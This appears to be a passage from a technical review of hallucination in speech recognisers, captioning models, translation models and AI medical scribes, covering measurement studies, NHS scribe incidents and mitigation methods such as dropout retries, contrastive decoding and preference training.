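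Grounding tests built from ordinary documents also can't detect every use of memory. The Goldsmith article names Boris Johnson as the current mayor of London. If a model is asked who the mayor is and answers "Johnson", it may have used the article or its memory. To tell which, a researcher can edit the article so that the mayor is Stephen Greenhalgh, who was really one of Johnson's deputies. An answer of "Greenhalgh" then indicates that the model used the document, while "Johnson" indicates that it relied on memory.

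Goyal and colleagues tracked how much a model relied on its input over the course of instruction training by giving it inputs that contradicted what it had learned.

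## Does it happen when the input is a recording or an image, and who is harmed?

Editing an article can show whether a model used the article or its own memory, but someone has to plan the edits and the questions. A recording in which nobody speaks provides a simpler test for speech recognition, because the correct transcript is empty and any words in the output are unsupported.

Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper is an encoder-decoder Transformer, like most of the translation models, but its encoder takes audio, up to 30 seconds at a time. Some newer systems are more accurate, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people still download Whisper's large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

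### Sentences that nobody said

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

To find invented passages, the researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts reproduced these words almost correctly, but the first added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers then checked these by hand. This method probably undercounts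 inventions, because it misses any that came out the same both times.

The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Over the two runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful in at least one of three ways. Of the 312 transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained false authority, such as a web link or phrases typical of a video presenter. In one case, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people.

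The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since 41% of the aphasia group's audio contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% of the control group's. When Koenecke and colleagues accounted for pauses, length and the speaker's background, aphasia was no longer a significant predictor at the usual 5% level. However, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by some of the same researchers, found that aphasia was still a strong predictor after accounting for pauses and background noise. The researchers confirmed 56 hallucinations in Whisper transcripts from October 2023, and 53 of them were in transcripts of people with aphasia.

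OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments the next month, only 12 still led to hallucinations. They found one new case in a random sample of 250 segments, so the update had not simply shifted the hallucinations to other segments.

Neither study found any hallucinations in services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI. The earlier study's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked segments where Whisper had failed and compared the services on those. Another service might fail on different segments.

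Invented sentences also occur in other kinds of speech. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports them in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one of the four, Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much" into a woman's account of her mother's death.

### Why the usual score hides the problem

Developers usually judge transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

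Suppose someone says the seven-word sentence "He said he would meet her there". One system substitutes "meat" for "meet", and another inserts "armed" at the end. Each makes one error, so both have a word error rate of 1/7, or 14%. A reader can easily correct the first error, but the second makes the appointment sound like a threat.

Longer invented passages raise the word error rate more, but the increase is smaller in a longer recording. Adding "I will come back and kill you" to the transcript of a 1,000-word interview raises the rate by 0.7 percentage points. Correctly transcribing ten words that a speaker repeated while stuttering would raise it by 1 point if the reference transcript leaves the repetitions out.

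A speech recognition service with a lower word error rate can still hallucinate more. In Mei and colleagues' audit of six services, Microsoft's had the highest word error rate, at 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for the control group, but no confirmed hallucinations. Whisper had a lower error rate and was the only service with confirmed hallucinations.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

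In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, after removing music and anything labelled as a human voice. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the files. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited a video's subtitle writers.

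Barański and colleagues attribute the stock phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. If those transcripts paired many different sounds at the ends of videos with the same few phrases, the training data would resemble the repeated targets that made small translation models produce stock answers. The researchers did not retrain Whisper to test this explanation.

Some of the output was related to the sound. Animal noises often led to words such as "woof", which a person might accept as a description. But when the researchers cut or extended 200 of the files, the text usually changed. Words appeared in 52% of files at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds.

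Whisper can hallucinate on non-speech sounds even when the recording also contains speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before or after them. With 30-second additions, they detected loops or known stock phrases in 44.5% of the transcripts. Widening the beam from one to five raised the average rate across all lengths of added sound from 19.5% to 28.2%. Wider beams similarly increased hallucination in translations of unfamiliar text.

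Published rates depend heavily on what counts as output. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. The model produced text for every clip, but only 26 of the outputs (61.9%) contained words, and the rest were only punctuation. For music, the share with words was 97%.

Hallucinations also depend on how the recordings were cut. Zolkepli searched Whisper's transcripts of two collections for repeated loops of text and for words where a speech detector found no voice. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which is drawn from YouTube, but in only 0.4% from GigaSpeech, which is drawn from podcasts and YouTube. GigaSpeech's editors had cut its clips to fit the speech, which removed most of the stretches where Whisper fails.

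A system that never writes anything would pass a test that used only silence, so Zolkepli also measured how often each model recovered short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice. One version of Whisper, further trained on Malay speech and non-speech sounds, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. When Zolkepli trained a model on both non-speech audio and recordings of the stock phrases, it wrote words for only 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

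### Can a few attention heads explain it?

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 responsible for hallucination. They used 8,732 clips of city sounds, each up to four seconds long, and counted any output as a hallucination. Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of the clips, and for more than half it wrote only "so".

Each layer of the decoder has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19. The researchers switched off heads by number, first one number at a time and then in combinations. They also trained heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the results, with word error rates on two standard sets of read English.

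| Change to the decoder | Clips with any output | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 trained on non-speech | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained on non-speech | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Training the three heads also reduced the number of outputs longer than five tokens from 742 to 91. The last row shows the extreme case, a system that passes the silence test because it never transcribes anything.

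The researchers changed the three heads in each of the decoder's 32 layers, so the training altered 96 of its 640 self-attention heads, and "three heads" is a slightly misleading description. The heads' effects don't simply add up, since switching off head 1 alone helped more than switching off heads 1 and 11 together.

The success of adjusting self-attention, which handles the text already written, doesn't show that this text is to blame, because changes elsewhere also reduce hallucination. Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, adjusted cross-attention heads, which bring in the audio, and the hallucination rate on the same collection of city sounds fell from 89.2% to 1.9%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, altered the output of the audio encoder, before the decoder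 had written anything, and reduced the rate on their non-speech recordings from 86.9% to 27.3%. These results don't show where the fault originated either, since changes in all three places can stop much of the unwanted text.

The type of decoder seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues ran the same clips through a recogniser that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which produced text for only 13.5% of them. A CTC model can label each short slice of audio with a piece of text or a blank, and its choice doesn't depend on the labels it has already chosen.

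In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last block of the audio encoder in two speech recognisers of other designs, one of them a CTC model. Nearly every transcript changed, but the new text was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. Apparently, losing the input is not enough to produce a convincing false sentence, and the model must also be good at writing sentences without it.

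### Newer transcribers

Speech recognition systems from companies other than OpenAI now hallucinate too, though Koenecke and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI's product. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark text with no phonetic resemblance to anything in the audio, a rule that separates inventions from misheard words. All seven systems, including three from Nvidia, hallucinated in 21% to 44% of the clips. The researchers had chosen clips on which the systems disagreed, so ordinary rates must be far lower.

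Many of these inventions were short phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", but others changed the meaning. Ten phrases made up 83% of the inventions from Nvidia's Parakeet. Hallucinations also appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16.

Systems built around large language models rarely hallucinate when someone is speaking, but noise is still a problem for them. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports hallucination rates between 0.007% and 1.8% for five such systems on collections that include Mandarin, dialects and song lyrics. One of the five, Qwen3-ASR, had rates below 0.4% throughout, but in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, it wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings. The two papers may have used different versions of the system and different definitions of hallucination, but a gap this large suggests that low rates on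 speech are a poor guide to how a system handles recordings without speech.

General assistants that accept audio have a similar weakness. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what the speaker says in 192 recordings that contained only noise. GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2%. Both models are now old, and the question implies there is a speaker. Llama-Omni2 was right 99.9% of the time, but it averaged only 41% across all the speech tasks, so its success here may depend more on how it answers than on how well it detects speech.

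### Objects that are not in the picture

A photograph is never as empty as a silent recording, so researchers who study captions have to decide what it shows. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, did this for everyday objects with a measure called CHAIR. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

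Suppose one caption reads "A man at a table with a laptop and a cup", but the photograph has no cup. Another reads "A dog beside a bench", and its photograph shows both. The captions mention six objects, one of them invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/6, or 17%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIRₛ is 50%.

CHAIR counts an object as present if people outlined it in the image or mentioned it in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because either one alone overstated how often the models hallucinated. CHAIR checks only whether objects are present, so it misses a wrong colour or action, and a caption that names no objects gets a perfect score.

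The captioning systems that scored highest when their output was compared with human captions did not always invent fewer objects than other systems. Similarly, translation systems with good BLEU scores could still hallucinate.

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested whether captioning models wrongly added words that were likely given the preceding text. They compared the captioning models' mistakes with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. Captioning models that invented more objects tended to make mistakes that the language-only model also favoured. For instance, "cup" is a good guess after "a man at a table with a laptop and a", even without the photograph.

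Researchers still use CHAIR for current models, but they now ask for much longer descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows up to 512 tokens. A longer description has more chances to include an invented object, so CHAIRₛ scores are comparable only between outputs of similar length.

CHAIR shows when a caption mentions an object that is missing from the image, but it doesn't show whether the model used the image. Researchers can test this by removing the image or changing a detail that the rest of the scene makes likely, for example by painting out the laptop on an office desk. If the description still includes a laptop, the model probably inferred it from the desk or from typical captions. HalluAudio's question about an absent speaker is the equivalent test for sound.

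### Three faults in a medical note

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the note for the patient's record. Many first transcribe the recording and then have a language model summarise the transcript. A false statement can enter the note when the transcription model writes a similar-sounding word in place of the one spoken, when either model adds something with no basis, or when the summary misrepresents an accurate transcript.

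The two steps also have different sources, the audio for the transcriber and the transcript for the summariser. If the transcriber invents an instruction and the summariser copies it, the note is faithful to the transcript but not to the conversation. A program that compares the note only with the transcript would not detect the invention. Language models are also poor at spotting inventions from the transcript alone. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), the best version of a detector based on Gemini 3.0 Flash had an F1 of 58.7% when it also received the correct transcript, and 32.8% when it did not.

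In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four of the cases. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a fifth, from a test consultation in a study of three commercial scribes. The table gives the most likely fault in each case, though confirming it would require both the recording and the transcript.

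| What went wrong | Likeliest fault | Other possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The note named a different drug with a similar name | Mishearing | The summariser confused the names |
| The note told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | Invention | The transcriber misheard another drug's name |
| "Null demyelination" became demyelination, a form of nerve damage | Unclear | Either step could have lost "null" |
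| A consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription was missing | Omission from the summary | The transcriber missed it |
| A splint that the clinician suggested and then rejected appeared as applied | Distortion | The transcriber missed the change of mind |

The patient in the demyelination case worked in the NHS and questioned the result. The hospital then corrected it. Someone without medical training might have believed the diagnosis.

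Fortune (2025) reported a case in which the tool was processing a document, so mishearing cannot explain the errors. The patient's record wrongly listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and a likely diagnosis of angina. The record attributed the document to a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The name and address look like template placeholders, which suggests that the model filled in a typical medical letter.

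Audits often count all these faults together. Ontario's auditor general found that AI scribes recommended by the province regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The tests used two simulated consultations, which is enough to show that the tools can fail but not to estimate how often.

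Even a low rate of invented text can affect many patients. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that Nabla, a medical scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than seven million visits. If each segment of a transcript independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing invented text, a 100-segment consultation would have about a 10% chance of containing some. People with aphasia face a higher risk and may also find it harder to get a wrong record corrected, because the condition often affects writing as well as speech.

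### Regulation, and the case for scribes

In January 2026, NHS England urged health providers to adopt scribes and published a list of 19 suppliers. According to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), the suppliers had self-certified that they met its core requirements. By the end of August, 27 scribes were in use in England. Stanciuc reports that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had not classified them as medical devices, so nobody had to show that they were safe and effective before doctors used them. The agency published guidance that month, but there was still no national oversight.

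Staff also do not need patients to opt in, because the NHS treats scribes as part of direct care. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), one patient said they had not known about the scribe and would have shared less with their doctor if they had. Telling patients also matters for accuracy, because they are often the ones who notice mistakes, and those who don't know software wrote the note have less reason to check it.

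Healthwatch England does not oppose AI scribes. Its deputy chief executive, Chris McCann, expects them to become more important in the NHS and wants regulators to set standards, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*.

Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at Heidi, which makes an AI scribe, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the notes critically, not regulation. But clinicians who were at the consultations had already missed the errors that Healthwatch England collected, and better training would not help a hospital find out which scribe makes fewer errors.

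The evidence of benefit is mostly about time. An NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and that appointments were 8.2% shorter. Hassey and Gooch (2026) criticize scribes in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* but do not dispute these figures. The evaluation put the saving at two to three minutes per consultation, so a clinician who spent two minutes checking each note would lose most of that time.

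## What reduces hallucination, and what does that reveal about its causes?

A remedy for hallucination can also test an explanation of it. For example, the success of minimum risk training made it more plausible that exposure bias is a cause. Such evidence is rarely conclusive, because most remedies change more than one thing.

### Trying again

The simplest remedy is to have the model translate the sentence again. Guerreiro and colleagues tested their version, DeHallucinator, on 200 translations with low sequence log-probability from their German–English collection. For each source, they generated ten new translations with dropout left on, which slightly alters the model each time. They scored the ten with COMET-QE and replaced the original with the highest-scoring one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its former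 level. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. The luck lies in the model's exact parameters, because beam search without dropout always gives the same output for the same sentence. The experiment shows that at least one retry with a slightly altered model usually translates the sentence correctly, but not that most retries do. If each retry had an independent one-in-six chance of being correct, ten retries would include at least one correct translation 84% of the time.

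Dale and colleagues compared dropout with other ways of generating alternative translations from the same model, including a wider beam, random sampling and versions of beam search designed for variety. Dropout combined with beam search gave the best final translations. This suggests that the search procedure is not the main problem, because the unaltered model's other candidates were apparently often bad too, while the small changes dropout makes inside the model led to better ones.

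Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest for DeHallucinator to repair. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that these come from near-copies in the training data, which would make them more stable. The scorer, COMET-QE, may also have contributed, since it is poor at recognising fully detached output. Dale and colleagues tested this with 150 translations of each type. The table gives average COMET scores, where higher is better.

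| Translation kept | Fully detached | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.23 | −0.97 |
| Best of ten according to COMET-QE | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Best of ten according to source contribution | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| Best of ten according to LaBSE | −0.07 | −0.12 |

With LaBSE as the scorer, the fully detached cases no longer lagged behind. In a separate human evaluation of 200 sentences, all three scorers reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Source contribution reduced them about as much as COMET-QE did, although it uses only the translation model.

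Retrying also works for language models. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg sampled 40 alternatives for each hallucination from ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, and kept the one that LaBSE rated highest. According to their detector, this repaired 99.6% of the cases. Switching to an older translation model, NLLB, repaired 96.5%, even though NLLB hallucinated about 14 times as often overall, so the two systems evidently fail on different sentences.

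The target language matters too. Of about half a million English sentences, 2,178 led to hallucinations in Chinese, 202 in Czech, and only 17 in both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so some sentences do carry a higher risk, although Tang and colleagues conclude that the source sentences show no strong pattern. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals were significantly associated with hallucination in some of the languages.

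### Favouring words that depend on the source

If a hallucination barely depends on its source, it should be about as likely with a different one. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, use this idea to change how a model chooses words. They pair each source x with a random other sentence x′ and search for the translation with the lowest

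cost = Σₜ −log [ p(yₜ | x, prefix) − λ × p(yₜ | x′, prefix) ]

The weight λ, which they set to 0.7, controls how heavily a word loses credit for being likely with the wrong source.

A medical model mistranslated *Wir haben ihn gefunden* ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". In a made-up first step, "Do" has a probability of 0.40 with either the right source or a random one, while "We" has 0.30 with the right source and 0.02 with the random one. Greedy search picks "Do". With λ = 0.7, the contrast gives "Do" a score of 0.40 − 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.12 and "We" a score of 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.286, so the search picks "We" instead. Because λ is below 1, a function word that is almost certain with any source keeps part of its score and can still be chosen.

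Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on two multilingual models, the small M2M-100 and SMaLL100, in 57 translation directions, mostly between languages with little training data. They used a chrF score below 10 as a rough sign of hallucination. For M2M-100, the share of such translations fell from 7.3% to 2.4%, and the share with loops fell from 9.3% to 2.0%. The method is well suited to reducing loops because they depend so little on the source. *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models* (Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch, 2024) also reports gains for M2M models. On sentences that originally led to hallucinations, average COMET scores rose by up to 14.6 points for the small model and 11.0 for the medium one.

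The method has drawbacks. The model has to make two predictions for every word, and in four directions between English and German or French, where M2M-100 had no measured failures, the average chrF score fell from 61.3 to 60.8. The number of translations mistakenly produced in English rose from 260 to 375 out of 57,684, possibly because the random source makes common words of the target language likely, so the method penalises those words but not English ones. Sennrich and colleagues added a second contrast, which penalises words that would be likely if the model were translating into English or the source language. This reduced the English outputs to 88 and the share of translations with a chrF score below 10 to 1.2%.

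### Favouring the document over memory

Context-aware decoding applies a similar contrast to language models that work from a document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compare the model's prediction with the document c to its prediction from the question or instruction q alone:

new p(yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | c, q, prefix) × [ p(yₜ | c, q, prefix) / p(yₜ | q, prefix) ]^α

The ratio in square brackets measures how much the document raises a word's probability. If α is 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding.

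In the paper's example, a document lists three World Cups won by Argentina, but the model answers "Two" from outdated training data. Suppose that "Two" has a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, while "Three" has 0.4 with it and 0.1 without it. All other answers together have 0.1 in both cases. With α = 1, the weights are 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.31 for "Two", 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for "Three" and 0.1 for the rest. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, "Three" has a probability of about 80%.

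The effect was large when documents contradicted what the models had learned. On a test that replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name, Shi and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On summaries of XSum articles, the model's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained much less, and the larger version's accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

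The gain on summaries is harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues sampled words at random according to their probabilities, and the formula also sharpens the distribution. If the model had no preference between words without the document, an α of 0.5 would raise each probability to the power of 1.5, which favours words that were already likely. Some of the improvement could therefore come from sampling unlikely words less often. This can't explain the results on altered passages, where they used greedy search, which always picks the most likely word.

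In image captioning, most of the benefit of contrastive decoding seems to come from choosing more probable words. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that contrast a normal prediction with one from degraded input, such as a noisy version of the picture. These methods also exclude words that are much less probable than the top candidate. The table gives the share of captions with at least one invented object for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that describes images.

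| How the model chose words | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image, unlikely words excluded | 57.2% |
| No contrast, unlikely words excluded | 53.4% |
| Random numbers in place of the contrast, unlikely words excluded | 51.4% |
| Greedy search | 50.0% |

The contrast raised the scores of invented objects slightly more often (66.5% of the time) than those of real ones (61.1%). Bendre and colleagues also asked the model yes-or-no questions about objects and found that it could still tell fairly well which ones were present when given the degraded input. Subtracting the prediction made from that input therefore cancelled much of the information the subtraction was meant to bring out.

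The finding does not directly apply to source-contrastive translation, because a random German sentence contains almost none of the real source's content, and Sennrich and colleagues used beam search, which already favours probable outputs. But the finding does show that a fall in hallucination under contrastive decoding is weak evidence about the cause unless researchers also test greedy search and random changes of the same size.

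### When the contrast damages a good answer

Context-aware decoding can change a correct answer to a wrong one. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It correctly answered "Michael Gambon" with or without a passage that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor. This is probably because the method favors answers that the passage makes more likely, and the passage could add little to an answer the model already knew.

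To solve this, Tao and Agrawal apply the contrast only when the model's confidence is low. If the predictions with and without the passage are similar and the one without it has high confidence, their method uses that one. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that has high confidence, and the contrast if it doesn't.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others on six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method preserved scores on ordinary passages but raised them by only 0.3 points on altered ones. Plain context-aware decoding raised scores on altered passages by 7.8 points but lowered them on ordinary passages by 2.1.

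Lee and colleagues avoided the trade-off with a method that keeps an answer if its words occur in the passage and otherwise tries up to two contrastive replacements. Scores rose by 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, where only four of 24,639 correct answers became wrong. When they used the same check to decide when to apply plain context-aware decoding, the score rose by 3.4 points on ordinary passages and barely changed on altered ones. The loss on ordinary passages had therefore come from changing answers that the passage already supported. The full method processes 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, compared with 1.18 times for context-aware decoding.

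The check is simple because the answers are short and often appear word for word in the passage. It would be harder for translations, which share few words with their source, and for summaries, which can combine supported words into a false claim. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes a related method for summaries and answers that directly raises the scores of words the source supports.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that context-aware methods assume the document is trustworthy. This assumption suits translation, but a person who wants a true answer may be worse off if the model follows a mistaken document more closely.

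### Training on repaired hallucinations

Retrying and contrastive decoding add work every time the model runs, whereas Tang and colleagues did the work once, during training. They had ALMA-7B-R translate 27 million English news sentences into five languages and used BLASER 2.0-QE to find the hallucinations. Hallucination rates were about 0.01% for German, 0.04% for Czech and Russian, 0.08% for Icelandic and 0.45% for Chinese. They then repaired the hallucinations by retrying, which gave about 16,600 pairs, each with a bad translation and a better one.

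Training on these pairs minimises a loss with two parts. Leaving out a small adjustment, it is

loss = −log p(good | x) − log σ( β × log [ p(good | x) / p(bad | x) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the gap between the two translations counts. The first part rewards the model for making the good translation likely. The second, called the preference loss, rewards it for making the good translation more likely than the bad one.

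Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities are −20 for the good translation and −10 for the bad one. The first part of the loss is then 20, and the second is −log σ(−1) = 1.31. If training moves the log-probabilities to −12 and −30, the two parts fall to 12 and 0.15. If training instead moved them to −40 and −60, the model would become far less likely to write either translation, but the second part would still fall, to 0.13. Only the first part, which would rise to 40, would penalize this change.

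Tang and colleagues tested each part separately on about half a million sentences per language. The table shows how many hallucinations the detector found.

| Target language | Before training | First part only | Preference loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 216 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 124 | 5 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 441 | 72 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 127 | 83,836 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 931 | 174 | 73 |

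The preference loss alone worked well in four languages but failed badly in Russian. The first part alone, which is ordinary training on good translations, increased hallucination in three of the five. The model therefore needed both a good translation to learn from and a penalty for its own bad one, which standard training on references does not provide. This fits the finding that minimum risk training reduces hallucination, though neither result shows whether the model became less likely to start badly or more likely to recover when it did.

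On a separate test set, the average hallucination rate fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. Training only on the repaired hallucinations lowered the average COMET score from 81.8 to 80.8, but adding examples of ordinary good and bad translations brought it back to 81.6. The hallucination rate also fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%, in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data. The model must therefore have learned something more general than how to repair particular Chinese or German sentences.

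The main weakness is that the same detector, BLASER 2.0-QE, selected the training pairs and scored the results. If it misses some kind of hallucination, the training pairs won't include that kind and the test won't count it. The model could also learn to write translations that the detector rates too highly. The 96% reduction also depends on the threshold. It was 75% with a looser threshold that flagged 1.07% of the original translations.

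Tang and colleagues checked the result with a separate detector for repeated phrases, which confirmed the reduction. Repetition made up 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, so this check covers a large part of the improvement. The evidence is weaker for short fluent additions, which a score for the whole sentence can easily miss. Human comparisons of the sources with translations produced before and after the model's training could show whether these additions also became rarer.

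### Getting the model to start translating

Some failures happen because a language model never begins the task. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small general-purpose model, that control whether it starts translating. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts, then kept the 45 that pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence.

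When Wu and colleagues switched off the selected features in one late layer, the hallucination rate in English-to-Chinese translation rose by 48 percentage points. Features that pushed in inconsistent directions had little effect. Doubling the activity of a single feature in layer 12 lowered the hallucination rate, even in languages they had not used to find that feature.

| English into | Hallucination rate, unaltered | Feature doubled |
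|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

The altered model more often began its output with a label such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share rose from 46% to 77%. The feature therefore seems to help the model recognise that it should translate, which would explain refusals, empty outputs and text in the wrong language. Wu and colleagues count all of these as hallucinations. There is less reason to think that the feature prevents invented details once a translation is under way.

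Altering the model at every word is too slow for everyday use, so Wu and colleagues used the features to choose training data. They trained the model on 20,000 good English–Chinese pairs whose source sentences barely activated the features, and the hallucination rate fell from 19.2% to 0.9%. However, training on 20,000 random pairs reduced it to 3.6%. Ordinary translation training therefore removed most of the failures, as one would expect if the model had mainly failed to recognise the task. Features from the small Gemma model also helped to choose data for a larger Gemma model, but gave no clear advantage for a Llama model.

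### Comparing the remedies

The table includes two remedies from earlier sections, minimum risk training and cleaner training data. The size of the effects can't be compared between rows, because the studies used different models and definitions of failure. A rate that starts at 35% on unfamiliar text can also fall much further than one that starts at 0.127% on ordinary news.

| Remedy | Suspected cause | Effect | Cost | What remains |
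|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying with dropout | A bad output that small changes in the model can avoid | Correct translations among flagged ones rose from 33% to 85% | A detector, and ten more translations of each flagged sentence | About a third of the hallucinations, and any the detector misses |
| Source-contrastive decoding | Words that are likely whatever the source says | chrF scores below 10 fell from 7.3% to 2.4% of translations | Two predictions per word, and slightly worse translation between common languages | More output in English, unless developers add a second contrast |
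| Context-aware decoding | Reliance on memory instead of the document | 7.8 points higher on altered passages, 2.1 lower on ordinary ones | Two predictions per word | Damage to answers that were already right |
| Training on repaired hallucinations | No penalty for the model's own bad outputs | Rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005% | Translating 27 million sentences, then further training | Errors that the detector can't recognise |
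| Doubling a task feature | Failure to start translating | Rate fell from 19.2% to 10.4% into Chinese | A change to the model's internal state at every word | About half the failures, probably including most invented details |
| Minimum risk training | Training only on correct prefixes | Rate fell from 35% to 29% and from 33% to 26% on unfamiliar text | Sampling and scoring translations during training | About four fifths of the hallucinations |
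| Further training on cleaner data | Training pairs that the source doesn't explain | Loops fell by 55% in the teacher models | Selecting the data and training again | Nearly half the loops |
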